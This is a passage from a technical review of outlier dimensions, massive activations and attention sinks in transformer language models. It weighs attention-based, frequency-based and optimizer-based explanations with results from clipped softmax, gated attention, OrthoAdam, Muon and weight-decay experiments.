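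This also makes sense of their experiment with zeros and averages. Replacing the massive activations with their averages leaves the key and value almost unchanged. Setting them to zero removes the sink, so heads in all later layers spread their attention over ordinary tokens and add outputs the model never learned to handle.

### Giving attention another way to do nothing

If heads use outliers to do nothing, a model with an easier way of doing nothing should not develop them. Bondarenko and colleagues tested this by training models from scratch with two changes to attention. The first, clipped softmax, stretches the attention weights slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

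$$\text{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\,\text{softmax}(s)+\gamma,\;0,\;1\big), \qquad \gamma\le 0,\;\zeta\ge 1.$$

With $\gamma=-0.03$ and $\zeta=1$, every weight below about 2.9 percent becomes exactly zero. The BERT model read 128 tokens at a time, so a head that spreads its attention evenly gives each token a weight of 0.8 percent, which is below the cutoff, and the head adds nothing. The other change, gated attention, multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, which a small learned function computes from the current token's vector.

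The table shows the largest value and the kurtosis of the attention layers' outputs. The kurtosis is computed over many tokens at once, so it can exceed the number of dimensions.

| Model | Attention | Perplexity | Largest value | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Standard | 4.49 | 735 | 3,076 |
| BERT-base | Clipped softmax | 4.39 | 21.5 | 80 |
| BERT-base | Gated | 4.45 | 39 | 201 |
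| OPT-125M | Standard | 15.84 | 340 | 1,778 |
| OPT-125M | Clipped softmax | 16.29 | 63 | 19,728 |
| OPT-125M | Gated | 15.55 | 8.7 | 19 |
| OPT-1.3B | Standard | 12.13 | 428 | 2,756 |
| OPT-1.3B | Gated | 12.21 | 67 | 444 |

In BERT, both changes removed most of the outliers without raising perplexity. Results from other variants of the clipped softmax fit the explanation well. Allowing weights of exactly 1 made no difference to the outliers, and neither did setting $\gamma=-0.003$, which removes only weights below 0.3 percent and so doesn't remove evenly spread attention. Results were similar in a small vision transformer, where either change reduced the largest value from 359 to below 80.

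The clipped softmax failed on OPT-125M, where kurtosis rose elevenfold, and Bondarenko and colleagues have no explanation. The cause may be that OPT, unlike BERT, lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The tenth token, for example, can attend to only ten tokens, so spreading its attention evenly gives each of them 10 percent. That is probably too much for clipping to remove, so early tokens would still need a sink.

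Sun and colleagues gave each head of a small GPT-2 model a learned key $k'$ and a learned value $v'$ that do not belong to any token:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^\top\; k']}{\sqrt d}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V\\ v'^\top\end{bmatrix}.$$

They compared the model with explicit keys and values to an ordinary GPT-2 and to one that had an extra learned token at the start of every text. All three performed equally well, but only the model with explicit keys and values had no massive activations. Its largest values increased gradually with depth instead of jumping in one layer. The extra token alone did not prevent massive activations, presumably because the model still had to give that token a distinctive key.

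They found a related effect in DINOv2-reg, a vision transformer trained with extra tokens called registers. In its largest version, massive activations occurred only on one register, which received most of the attention. Fixing all the registers to their average values at every layer left ImageNet accuracy unchanged at 87.0 percent, so the registers also act as constants.

*From Attention to Activation* reports that 98 percent of attention heads in Llama models attend most strongly to the first token, and also attributes this to the softmax. It proposes softmax-1, which adds 1 to the softmax's denominator and is equivalent to giving every head a sink with a score of 0 and a value of zero. But the paper attributes the large activations mainly to the Adam optimizer, so on this view sinks and outliers have separate causes.

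### Attention sinks without massive activations

Sun, Canziani and colleagues looked for the separate causes by training Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, changing one thing at a time. The third column of the table gives their sink ratio, roughly the share of heads that attend strongly to the first token.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest value |
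|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 45% | 520 |
| Input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61% | 153 |
| Gate on each head, computed from the current vector | 10.1 | 6% | 186 |
| Gate on each head, the same for every token | 10.1 | 41% | 1,884 |
| 512 heads of 8 dimensions instead of 32 heads of 128 | 10.7 | 11% | 1,205 |
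| Training loss only from positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13% | 38,470 |

DynamicTanh squashes each coordinate separately instead of dividing the vector by its size, so a model that uses it cannot turn a massive activation into a nearly constant vector by shrinking the other coordinates. The model's largest value is therefore small, but it has more sinks than the standard model, so sinks do not require massive activations. The last row shows that large massive activations do not guarantee many sinks either.

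A gate that responds to the current vector makes sinks almost unnecessary, but a gate with the same setting for every token does not, nor does one computed only from the token's position. Heads therefore use sinks to switch off on some tokens and stay on for others.

Shi and colleagues conclude instead that massive activations cause sinks. In Qwen3-4B, the massive activation appears in the MLP of layer 7 and strong sinks follow in layer 8. However, a sink is already visible in layer 7's attention, which runs before that MLP. They attribute this early sink to the first token's direction, which they say has already become rigid by then.

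From layer 7 onward, they also zeroed the coordinates with the largest gains in the attention input of the token with the massive activation, which weakened the sink. Zeroing 10 percent of the coordinates without retraining raised the average score on five benchmarks from 64.4 to 64.9. Zeroing all of them reduced it to 37.9, but fine-tuning with all of them zeroed brought it back to 62.2. The small improvement is weak evidence that sinks are too strong in normal models. The large drop and recovery are more informative, because they suggest that the model depends on its sinks but can largely learn to do without this one.

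Both groups could be right about the cause. In a trained model of the usual design, weakening the massive activation weakens the sink, because the model learned to produce the sink from the massive activation. A model trained with a different normalization produces its sinks by another mechanism.

### Over-mixing is noise between tokens

It is useful for an attention head to be able to do nothing, partly because attention makes tokens more alike. Each head adds an average of other tokens' values, and after many layers the shared part can outweigh what was specific to each token. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that sinks limit this over-mixing.

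A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. It starts with 100 tokens whose vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Each layer adds the average of all 100 vectors to every token's vector. After five layers, any two tokens have a cosine similarity of 0.91. If 90 percent of the attention goes to a sink with a value of zero instead, the similarity is only 0.016. Real heads don't copy whole vectors or attend evenly, so the real effect is smaller but in the same direction.

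This is a kind of noise suppression, but the noise differs from interference. Over-mixing puts one token's information where it does not belong, while interference is a false reading within a single vector and occurs even in a text of one token. A model with more dimensions than features would have no interference, but its heads would still need a way to avoid mixing.

Attention sinks could also reduce interference indirectly, by keeping unneeded features out of the residual stream. When a head copies such features into a vector, they interfere with the features already there. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, 100 additional active features of strength 1 would raise the typical false signal from 0.16 to 0.22. Researchers could test whether sinks reduce interference by measuring feature readouts in models with and without gates.

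Over-mixing should be worse in long texts, since there is more to mix, so sinks should be more common there. But in experiments by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, raising the maximum training length from 256 to 4,096 tokens increased the sink ratio only from 42 to 46 percent. When the loss covered only positions from 2,048 to 4,096, the ratio fell to 1.2 percent. They conclude that sinks mainly help certain heads ignore distant tokens and concentrate on nearby ones. This still limits mixing, but it depends on whether distant context is useful rather than on how much there is.

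The attention account explains massive activations well, because a sink needs a token that differs from the others. It doesn't explain a coordinate that is large on nearly every token, since such a coordinate can't set any one token apart. GPT-OSS has outlier dimensions without sinks on real tokens. The retraining experiments don't help much, because their results give only the largest value and not how many tokens share a large coordinate, so even the model whose largest value was 92 could have several outlier dimensions.

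### Token frequency in BERT

BERT's outlier dimensions are harder to classify because they are large on most tokens but also vary in size with the kind of token. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) compared the values in dimensions 308 and 381 of BERT-base with how often each input token occurs in text like BERT's training data. Both dimensions correlated with frequency far more than random dimensions did, 308 mostly in the early layers and 381 in the middle ones.

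The same dimensions affect attention. In BERT, many heads attend to separators and punctuation from every position, which produces vertical stripes in a plot of the attention weights. When Puccetti and colleagues removed the outlier dimensions, the stripes disappeared in the example they plotted. Across 1,500 sequences, tokens with larger values in these dimensions tended to receive more attention. Separators and punctuation are among the most frequent tokens, so the correlation with frequency could partly reflect their use as attention sinks. However, leaving out the special tokens did not change the overall pattern.

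One experiment tested whether frequency causes outliers by training three small BERT models from the same initialization. The first model's training text had a separator after every sentence. The second's had one only after every 256 tokens, which cut the number of separators by a factor of about ten. The third's had separators after every sentence, but random rare tokens replaced many of the common tokens.

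| Training text | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy without the most important outlier dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Separator after each sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| Separator after 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Common tokens partly replaced | 76.8% | 74.4% |

The last row supports the frequency account, since the model hardly depended on any outlier dimension. But the altered text also made the model worse, and Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain some of the difference. The model also still had two dimensions with unusually large parameters, although removing them did less damage. The second row is harder to reconcile with their view that the separator's high frequency contributes to outliers, because the model depended more on its outlier dimension when there were far fewer separators.

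They also found outlier dimensions in a vision transformer. Removing two of them lowered its accuracy on a 100-class image classification task from 92.5 to 84.9 percent. They found none in a protein model or an audio model, and suggest this is because those models' vocabularies are too small. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a vision transformer has no vocabulary.

### A default prediction in the last layer

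In models that predict the next token, a large constant coordinate in the last layer can be used to favor frequent words. The output matrix multiplies the coordinate by a different weight for each vocabulary token, which gives every token a fixed bonus or penalty. A bonus for frequent words is a sensible starting point for prediction because a few words make up much of any text.

Macocco and colleagues tested eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 50,000 passages from Wikipedia. Each model read 100 words and predicted the next token. The researchers counted a dimension as an outlier if its median magnitude was among the top 1 percent of all last-layer values, and then set the outlier dimensions to zero.

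| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full → without | Distinct tokens predicted, full → without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% → 34.3% | 7,504 → 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% → 41.9% | 6,334 → 7,098 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% → 41.8% | 8,034 → 12,030 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1% → 41.0% | 8,317 → 13,320 |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% → 32.2% | 8,171 → 11,233 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% → 42.5% | 7,911 → 9,026 |
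| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% → 48.0% | 8,229 → 8,539 |
| Stable LM 12B | 23 | 49.4% → 30.2% | 8,029 → 1,821 |

In the first five models, accuracy fell and the predictions became more varied. Setting the same number of random dimensions to zero changed accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. In the reverse experiment, which kept only the 36 outlier dimensions of Pythia-12B, the model predicted 195 different tokens across the 50,000 passages and chose "the" for 15,272 of them.

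Macocco and colleagues then split each token's score into the part from the outlier dimensions and the part from the others. In Pythia-12B, the 36 outlier dimensions raise the score of "the" by about 5, which multiplies its odds by about 150 compared with a token that gets no bonus. They add this bonus even where the model correctly predicts "States". In that case, the other 5,084 dimensions favor "States" strongly enough to outweigh it. The outlier dimensions thus act as a constant, which the other dimensions correct according to context.

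Predicting frequent words by default helps when the context gives little guidance, but it does not make the other features easier to read. In that respect it resembles the neurons that reduce a model's confidence before its final prediction.

The result seems to contradict Puccetti and colleagues' finding that BERT predicts frequent tokens more often after losing its outlier dimensions, but the experiments are very different. Removing the dimensions in all of BERT's layers disrupts attention and much else, and a model that can no longer use the context may well fall back on common words. Removing them only in the last layer takes away the direct bonus and leaves the earlier computation intact.

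Results from the other three models limit the account's scope. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, the outlier dimensions contribute almost nothing to the scores of the tokens they seem to favor. Stable LM depends heavily on its outlier dimensions, but removing them makes it predict fewer distinct tokens, not more.

Checkpoints of Pythia-12B suggest that the model learned to predict frequent words by default before it had most of its outlier dimensions. At step 500 it had only one, but already predicted words such as "the" and "of" too often. By step 3,000 it had 22, but removing them lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. By step 64,000 it had 21, and removing them lowered accuracy by 5.4 points. Predicting frequent words therefore doesn't require outlier dimensions, although the model later used them for this.

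Most of these dimensions are not outliers in earlier layers, so the account explains little about outliers that persist through the middle of a model. Some may not be unusual in the last layer's residual stream either, because Macocco and colleagues calculate the scores directly from these dimensions' values, which must therefore already include the final normalization and its gain. In Pythia-12B, outlier dimensions have 16 of the 52 unusually large gains and 20 of the 39 unusually large shifts in that normalization.

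Gains and shifts act on one coordinate at a time, which could explain why Pythia's default lies on individual coordinates. In Llama-3-8B, however, Macocco and colleagues found only one source, the output matrix of the last MLP. That matrix could write the same constant in any direction, so the need for a default does not explain why the constant occupies so few coordinates.

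## Outliers as a product of training: the optimizer, gradients and weight decay

A model might benefit from a large component in its residual stream for several reasons, but none of them explains why the component lies along a single coordinate, since rotating the whole model would leave its outputs unchanged. The component's size and its alignment with a coordinate may therefore have different causes. The training process could explain the alignment even if the component is large because it serves some function.

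Suppose a stream has 4,096 dimensions with ordinary coordinates of about 1, plus a constant component of length 640. If the component lies along one axis, that coordinate is 640 and the kurtosis is about 4,000. If it points in a random direction, it shifts a typical coordinate up or down by about 10, and the kurtosis is about 3. The component has the same effect on thresholds and rescaling in both cases. A kurtosis of 3 shows that no coordinate stands out, but the stream may still contain a large component.

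### How Adam favors individual coordinates

Plain gradient descent changes the weights by a fixed multiple of the gradient. If we rotate the residual stream and all the matrices that read from it or write to it, the gradients and every training step rotate too, so training produces a rotated copy of the same model. Since the random starting weights favor no direction, an outlier along a coordinate axis would be a coincidence.

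Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient $g$ and one of the squared gradient:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)g_t^2, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

Apart from a correction in the first few steps, Adam divides each weight's update by its own $\sqrt{v_t}$, so the step depends on the choice of axes. Suppose two weights have a steady gradient of $(1, 0.01)$. Adam divides each entry by its own size and moves both weights by $\eta$. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes about $(0.70, 0.71)$, and Adam again moves both coordinates by $\eta$. In the original axes, that second step is $(1.41\eta, 0)$ instead of $(\eta, \eta)$. Gradient descent would take the same step in both cases.

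This breaks the symmetry, but it doesn't explain why a few coordinates grow much larger than the rest. If gradients were perfectly steady, Adam would move all weights equally far, and growth would be even. Noise may explain the difference, because it shrinks Adam's average step. For a gradient with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, that step is roughly $\eta\mu/\sqrt{\mu^2+\sigma^2}$. A weight with a constant gradient of 0.001 moves by the full $\eta$, while one with a mean gradient of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 10 moves by only $0.01\eta$ on average. Gradient descent would instead move the second weight 100 times as far as the first, on average. A coordinate that receives a weak but consistent push can therefore grow quickly under Adam.

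### Anthropic's rotation tests

In 2023, Elhage and colleagues ruled out other causes of outlier dimensions and came to suspect Adam. Their model had 200 million parameters and 1,280 dimensions. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 dimensions exceeded a magnitude of 6 at least once in a batch of about 131,000 tokens.

They first tested LayerNorm, which applies a separate gain to each coordinate. Replacing it with an RMSNorm that has one shared gain did not remove the outliers, and if anything the tails became slightly heavier.

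Rotating the finished model hardly changed its loss, which is evidence against another possible cause, limited floating-point precision. Floating-point arithmetic loses small numbers when it adds them to large ones, so a model might do better if it kept large and small features in separate coordinates. If the model had relied on this separation, rotating it should have hurt its performance.

Rounding could still have mattered during training. To test this, the team trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the layers and the residual stream. One model used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different rotation each time a layer read from the stream or wrote to it. Both performed essentially as well as the ordinary model, and the stream's kurtosis was almost exactly 3 in both.

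Rotating the vectors back into the layers' own coordinates made those from the model with one shared rotation about as heavy-tailed as the ordinary model's. In the model with separate rotations, the vectors had only small tails, mostly in early layers. The outliers therefore follow the coordinates in which the weights are stored, which Adam also uses, and they become strong only when many layers share those coordinates. Elhage and colleagues considered this good evidence that Adam causes the outliers, but they did not rule out another mechanism.

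Low kurtosis doesn't rule out large components. The model with a shared rotation had a kurtosis of 3 in its stream, but the large components were still present and became visible after a rotation. These experiments show that a model doesn't need outliers along the stream's coordinates, but they don't establish whether it can do without a large component. *S2D* (2026), a paper on making models easier to compress, cites them as confirmation of the broader claim that outliers are not functionally necessary.

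### Comparing optimizers

If Adam causes the alignment, plain gradient descent should not produce it. *S2D* cites a comparison in which excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed much lower throughout training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

*From Attention to Activation* contains a more detailed comparison using GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. RMSProp is a simpler relative of Adam that averages only the squared gradients. Softmax-1 lets an attention head attend to nothing.

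| Optimizer | Gain | Softmax-1 | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One per dimension | Yes | 26.6 | 230 | 629 |
| Adam | Shared | Yes | 26.6 | 140 | 432 |
| RMSProp | Shared | Yes | 27.4 | 71 | 302 |
| SGD with momentum | Shared | Yes | 25.3 | 5.0 | 18 |
| SGD without momentum | Shared | Yes | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13 |
| OrthoAdam | Shared | Yes | 26.8 | 3.0 | 44 |
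| OrthoAdam | Shared | No | 27.3 | 323 | 726 |
| OrthoAdam | One per dimension | Yes | 26.7 | 381 | 737 |

The SGD models trained for eight times as long as the others, so their perplexities aren't directly comparable. Still, SGD with momentum produced a good model with almost no outliers.

The paper tests the role of coordinates more directly with a new optimizer, OrthoAdam. It multiplies each gradient by a fixed random orthogonal matrix $Q$, computes Adam's averages and step in the rotated coordinates, and multiplies the step by $Q^\top$ to rotate it back. Each set of weights has its own $Q$, so layers no longer share the coordinates Adam works in. With a shared gain and softmax-1, the kurtosis fell from 140 to 3.0 at nearly the same perplexity.

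The last two rows show that the optimizer is only part of the cause. With one gain per dimension, the kurtosis under OrthoAdam was 381, higher than under Adam. Separate gains also treat coordinates individually, so they can apparently produce alignment even when the optimizer doesn't. The result without softmax-1 is harder to explain, because some coordinates still stood out even though neither the shared gain nor OrthoAdam should favor any of them.

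Longer training runs separated the first token from the rest. All the models in the next table have 130 million parameters and a shared gain.

| Model | Change | Perplexity | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | 22.9 | 515 | 142 |
| GPT-2 | Softmax-1 | 22.7 | 175 | 144 |
| GPT-2 | OrthoAdam | 23.1 | 446 | 20 |
| GPT-2 | Both | 22.8 | 10 | 7 |
| Llama 2 | None | 17.4 | 435 | 170 |
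| Llama 2 | Softmax-1 | 17.2 | 208 | 181 |
| Llama 2 | OrthoAdam | 17.4 | 436 | 170 |
| Llama 2 | Both | 17.3 | 4 | 7 |

In GPT-2, softmax-1 mainly affected the first token and OrthoAdam mainly affected the others. This matches the distinction between massive activations and outlier dimensions, and suggests that the two have partly separate causes. In Llama, OrthoAdam did nothing by itself but removed the outliers on all tokens when combined with softmax-1, so the paper's conclusion that the two phenomena are disjoint fits GPT-2 better than Llama.

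He, Noci and colleagues (2024) studied architecture and optimizer choices together in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*. They computed kurtosis from the RMS of each dimension over many tokens, so the lowest possible value is 1. Every type of normalization they tried, including one with no learned parameters, led to outliers. Removing the standard normalization layers greatly reduced them.

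SOAP runs Adam in rotated coordinates derived from the gradients. In a pre-norm model with 125 million parameters, replacing Adam with SOAP reduced the kurtosis from 61 to 5.1 and improved perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80. AdaFactor, another optimizer that works coordinate by coordinate, also produced fewer outliers when run in rotated coordinates.

They also reduced outliers without changing the optimizer, by lowering the learning rate or raising Adam's $\epsilon$. A larger $\epsilon$ reduces the boost that Adam gives to weights with small gradients. In a model with 7 billion parameters, raising it from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ lowered the peak kurtosis from above 600 to below 10, although the model learned considerably more slowly. A single optimizer setting can therefore largely prevent outliers at the size where Dettmers and colleagues saw them spread to every layer, at least in a short run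 of 6 billion tokens.

### When tokens become alike

He and colleagues also derived a relationship between outlier dimensions and the similarity of different tokens' vectors. Let $X$ have one row $x_\alpha$ for each of $n$ tokens and one column for each of $d$ dimensions, scaled so that the mean squared entry is 1. Then

$$n^2 d\,\text{Kurt}(X) + \sum_{i\neq j}\Big(\sum_\alpha X_{\alpha i}X_{\alpha j}\Big)^2 = \sum_{\alpha,\beta}(x_\alpha\cdot x_\beta)^2.$$

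The right side grows when the tokens' vectors become more alike, as they would if attention mixed them too much. The left side must then grow too, through larger outlier dimensions, stronger correlations between dimensions, or both. A large component shared by all tokens adds mostly to the kurtosis if it lies along one axis, and mostly to the correlations if it is spread across many axes.

In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the layer with the most extreme outliers had a kurtosis above 1,000 and an average similarity between tokens above 0.8. Both peaked at about the same point in training. He and colleagues note that this link depends on whether the optimizer works coordinate by coordinate. This dependence would be expected if similarity between tokens reflects a large shared component and Adam aligns that component with an axis. But the equation does not show whether the similarity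 or the outliers come first, because an outlier dimension with a nearly constant value would also make all the tokens look alike.

### Pre-training without the usual outliers

Most of these experiments used small models or short training runs. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama-style model on 1 trillion tokens and kept its excess kurtosis near zero throughout training.

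They replaced Adam with Muon for most of the weights. Muon treats the gradient of each weight matrix as a whole. If the gradient has the singular value decomposition $G = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ holds the strength of each direction, Muon replaces it with approximately $UV^\top$, which gives all directions the same strength. Rotating the gradient to $QG$ rotates the step to $QUV^\top$, so Muon favors no coordinate.

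The team also gave each normalization layer a single shared gain. Because they still trained the embeddings with Adam, they added a learned matrix after the embedding and another before the output matrix to spread out any outliers that arose there. They tested these changes on models trained on 100 billion tokens.

| Training method | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
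| Adam | 1,819 | 11.4 | 41.5 |
| Muon | 1,575 | 11.4 | 41.5 |
| Muon, shared gain and embedding matrices | 0.04 | 11.2 | 41.4 |

Muon by itself made little difference. Combining it with only one of the other two changes reduced excess kurtosis to 67 or 703, depending on the change, so all three were needed to eliminate the outliers. This supports the view that outliers result from an interaction between the optimizer and the parts of the architecture that treat coordinates individually. Models trained with Muon usually still use Adam for the embeddings and for parameters that aren't matrices, according to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026).

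Because Muon alone has a limited effect on outliers, current models trained with it may still have them. The same paper reports that Kimi K2 used a variant of Muon for pre-training, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with it.

Park and colleagues found that attention sinks persisted in their model even though it had no massive activations. In models trained with Adam, a few coordinates dominated the queries and keys of the sink heads, and most other tokens received strongly negative attention scores. In their model, many coordinates contributed and the scores were more balanced. A head can therefore strongly favor the sink without any extreme coordinate.

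### Gradients that collect at an attention sink

The optimizer helps to explain alignment, but not why a token's vector becomes so long. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) proposes that massive activations have a cause in the backward pass, the calculation that works back through the model from the loss to get the gradients.

Attention weights carry information forward and gradients backward. If $a_{ts}$ is the weight that token $t$ gives to token $s$, and $g_t$ is the gradient at the head's averaged value for token $t$, the gradient at the value vector of token $s$ is

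$$\nabla_{v_s} L = \sum_{t\ge s} a_{ts}\,g_t.$$

A sink that receives attention from thousands of tokens also receives gradients from all of them. Suppose 2,048 later tokens each give the first token half of their attention, and their gradients are equally large. The first token's value then receives 1,024 times the gradient of a single later token if the gradients all point the same way, and about 23 times if their directions are unrelated.

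Chen and colleagues measured this concentration in models they trained and in four released models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The gradient at the first token's attention input was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens. It came mainly through the value vectors and to a lesser extent through the keys. The first token's query receives no gradient because that token can attend only to itself.

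Normalization weakens these gradients before they return to the residual stream. With $x$ for the input of RMSNorm, $y$ for its output and $\lVert\gamma\rVert_\infty$ for the largest gain in magnitude,

$$\lVert\nabla_x L\rVert \le \frac{\lVert\gamma\rVert_\infty}{\text{RMS}(x)}\,\lVert\nabla_y L\rVert.$$

Normalization divides a vector by its RMS, so adding 1 to a coordinate changes the normalized vector much less if the RMS is 100 than if it is 1. The loss is therefore less sensitive to that change. In LLaMA2-7B, the token with the largest massive activation has an RMS of at least 41, compared with about 0.7 for a vector of average length, so the bound on this sensitivity is about 60 times tighter for that token.

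The measurements are consistent with this explanation. Gradients grew most inside the attention layers at tokens whose vectors had very large norms, and RMSNorm reduced them most at the same tokens. As a result, the gradient in the residual stream changed little from layer to layer. Chen and colleagues conclude that massive activations regulate the gradient that collects at a sink.

To test this, they gave the gradients another way to shrink. Their change, called V-scale, replaces each value vector $v$ with

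$$\hat v = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2 + C}\,v,$$

where $C$ is a learned scale for each head. Sink tokens usually have short value vectors, so V-scale strongly reduces both their values and the gradients that pass through them. If $\lVert v\rVert^2$ is a ninth of $C$, for example, gradients perpendicular to $v$ fall to 10 percent and those along $v$ to 28 percent. Long value vectors and their gradients barely change.

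In a model with 300 million parameters, V-scale reduced the median concentration of gradients at the first token from about 40 to 5.6. The attention sinks remained and became slightly stronger in some layers, while the first token's vector became much shorter. A model with 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern and performed about as well as the original on standard benchmarks. In texts of 8,192 tokens that contained several competing facts, it retrieved the right one 62 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for the original.

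V-scale also changes the values in the forward pass, so the team trained another 300-million-parameter model in which V-scale affected only the gradients. Massive activations shrank to a similar degree and the sinks mostly remained. This is the strongest evidence for the gradient account, because the architecture's forward computation was the same as in the ordinary model.

The account is weaker on how the extra gradient makes the vector grow. Training lowers the loss, and smaller gradients do not by themselves do that. One possible explanation is that RMSNorm's output doesn't depend on the length of its input, so the gradient that passes back through it is perpendicular to $x$, and a step perpendicular to a vector makes the vector longer. The vector of a token with a much larger gradient would then grow faster, until its length weakened the gradient. This is only a sketch, because training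 changes the weights that produce $x$, not $x$ itself. Chen and colleagues tested only Llama-like models without mixture-of-experts layers, and they do not rule out other influences such as the optimizer and the training data.

### How massive activations grow and decline

The inequality sets no upper limit on the size of a token's vector, and it doesn't predict where growth will stop or which coordinate will become large. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) studied both questions using checkpoints of the Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and models they trained themselves.

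Which coordinates become the largest seems to be an accident of training. In three versions of Pythia-410M trained with different random seeds, the three largest coordinates at the sink token were 357, 130 and 966 in one, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the last. McClendon and colleagues followed the training of one version and found that its final top three were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000 and remained so. We would expect this if coordinates start out equal and training amplifies small early differences, but they could not determine why some large coordinates survive and others later collapse.

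The size of the activation depends on weight decay, which pulls all the weights toward zero in proportion to a coefficient $\lambda$. For the weights $w$ that write to a coordinate, the team compared this pull with

$$G = -\frac{\langle w, g_w\rangle}{\lVert w\rVert^2},$$

where $g_w$ is their gradient. $G$ measures how strongly training lengthens $w$ relative to its current length, so $w$ grows if $G$ exceeds $\lambda$ and shrinks otherwise. In Pythia, the raw gradients gave a $G$ of about $10^{-4}$ for the large coordinates, far below the weight decay of $10^{-2}$. After Adam's division by the typical gradient size, $G$ was above $10^{-2}$ for these coordinates but near zero for random ones. Adam therefore helps to keep them large as well as to align them.

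In the team's own model with 51 million parameters, the peak size of the massive activation fell roughly as $\lambda^{-1/2}$, so quadrupling weight decay would halve it. They explain this as a balance between weight decay and a push that weakens as the activation grows. If the activation's size $m$ is proportional to the length of $w$ and the push is $c/m$, then

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \eta\left(\frac{c}{m} - \lambda m\right).$$

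At first $m$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$, and then it levels off at $\sqrt{c/\lambda}$. The observed weights also grew roughly as $\sqrt{t}$ before the peak. Stronger weight decay lowers the limit, which fits Ahmadian and colleagues' finding that it makes models easier to compress.

Weight decay also caused the later decline in overall activation scale. When the team continued training from a checkpoint near the peak without weight decay, the median magnitude kept rising. With weight decay, it fell by 11 percent at a constant learning rate and by 18 percent with the usual falling learning rate. The massive activation was noisier, and at a constant learning rate it leveled off instead of declining.

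Shrinking weights alone don't explain the decline. At the standard weight decay, the massive activation fell by about a fifth even though the weights that write it grew from a length of 10.8 to 11.5. McClendon and colleagues could not establish why.

They also tested whether the weakening of gradients depends on the token's largest coordinate or on its total size. When they removed a single large coordinate, the gradient followed the RMS of the whole vector, whichever coordinate it was. This test covered a narrow range, since removing the largest coordinate changed the RMS by only about 5 percent. In a more persuasive test, they enlarged either the massive activation alone or the 16 largest coordinates together, with the same effect on the RMS. During further training, the model removed 73 percent of the excess in the first case and 71 percent in the second. Training apparently responds to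 the token's total size.

These interventions used only the 51-million-parameter model, which was trained on about 2 billion tokens. Its coordinates formed a continuous range of sizes, with the massive activation at the top. In a fully trained Pythia-410M, the top three coordinates made up 99 percent of the sink token's squared length, up from 55 percent early in training. Controls that need other coordinates of similar size are impossible in that model, and the results may not carry over to it. The study also covered only the sink token, so it provides little evidence about dimensions that are large on every token.

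### Whether a training account excludes noise suppression

A large component in some direction could reduce the loss, and Adam could determine which coordinate becomes large. This version of the noise-suppression hypothesis is compatible with the evidence about alignment. It predicts that a model trained with OrthoAdam or Muon would still develop a large shared component, but spread over many coordinates, so kurtosis would not detect it.

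In a GPT-2 model with 350 million parameters, OrthoAdam and softmax-1 reduced the kurtosis on ordinary tokens from 162 to 3.1, but the largest value was still 333. If the coordinates are normally distributed, typical ones must be in the dozens, so the vectors remained long. Their length could come from one shared component or from the residual stream's ordinary growth with depth.

These models are evidence against the claim that transformers need outlier dimensions. Muon and SOAP are often better optimizers than Adam, so their advantage could hide a small loss in performance from removing the outliers. OrthoAdam is a fairer comparison because it learns about as fast as Adam. At 1.4 billion parameters, the model with OrthoAdam and softmax-1 reached a perplexity of 13.3, compared with 13.4 for the original. Any benefit that depends on a single dominant coordinate must therefore be very small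 at this scale, or something else in the model must replace it. Adam also does not make very large values unavoidable, since Qiu and colleagues used it to train models with much smaller activations.

The gradient account competes more directly with the noise-suppression hypothesis because it also explains size. If massive activations grew because they reduced noise in the forward pass, changing only the gradients at the value vectors should have left them the same reason to grow, but they shrank. This result doesn't carry over directly to an outlier dimension that is large on nearly every token, because most of those tokens receive little attention and have no unusual gradient to weaken. Chen and colleagues measured the length of ordinary tokens' vectors but not whether particular dimensions stood out in them, so their experiment doesn't show why outlier dimensions grow.

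## What happens when outliers are removed or replaced

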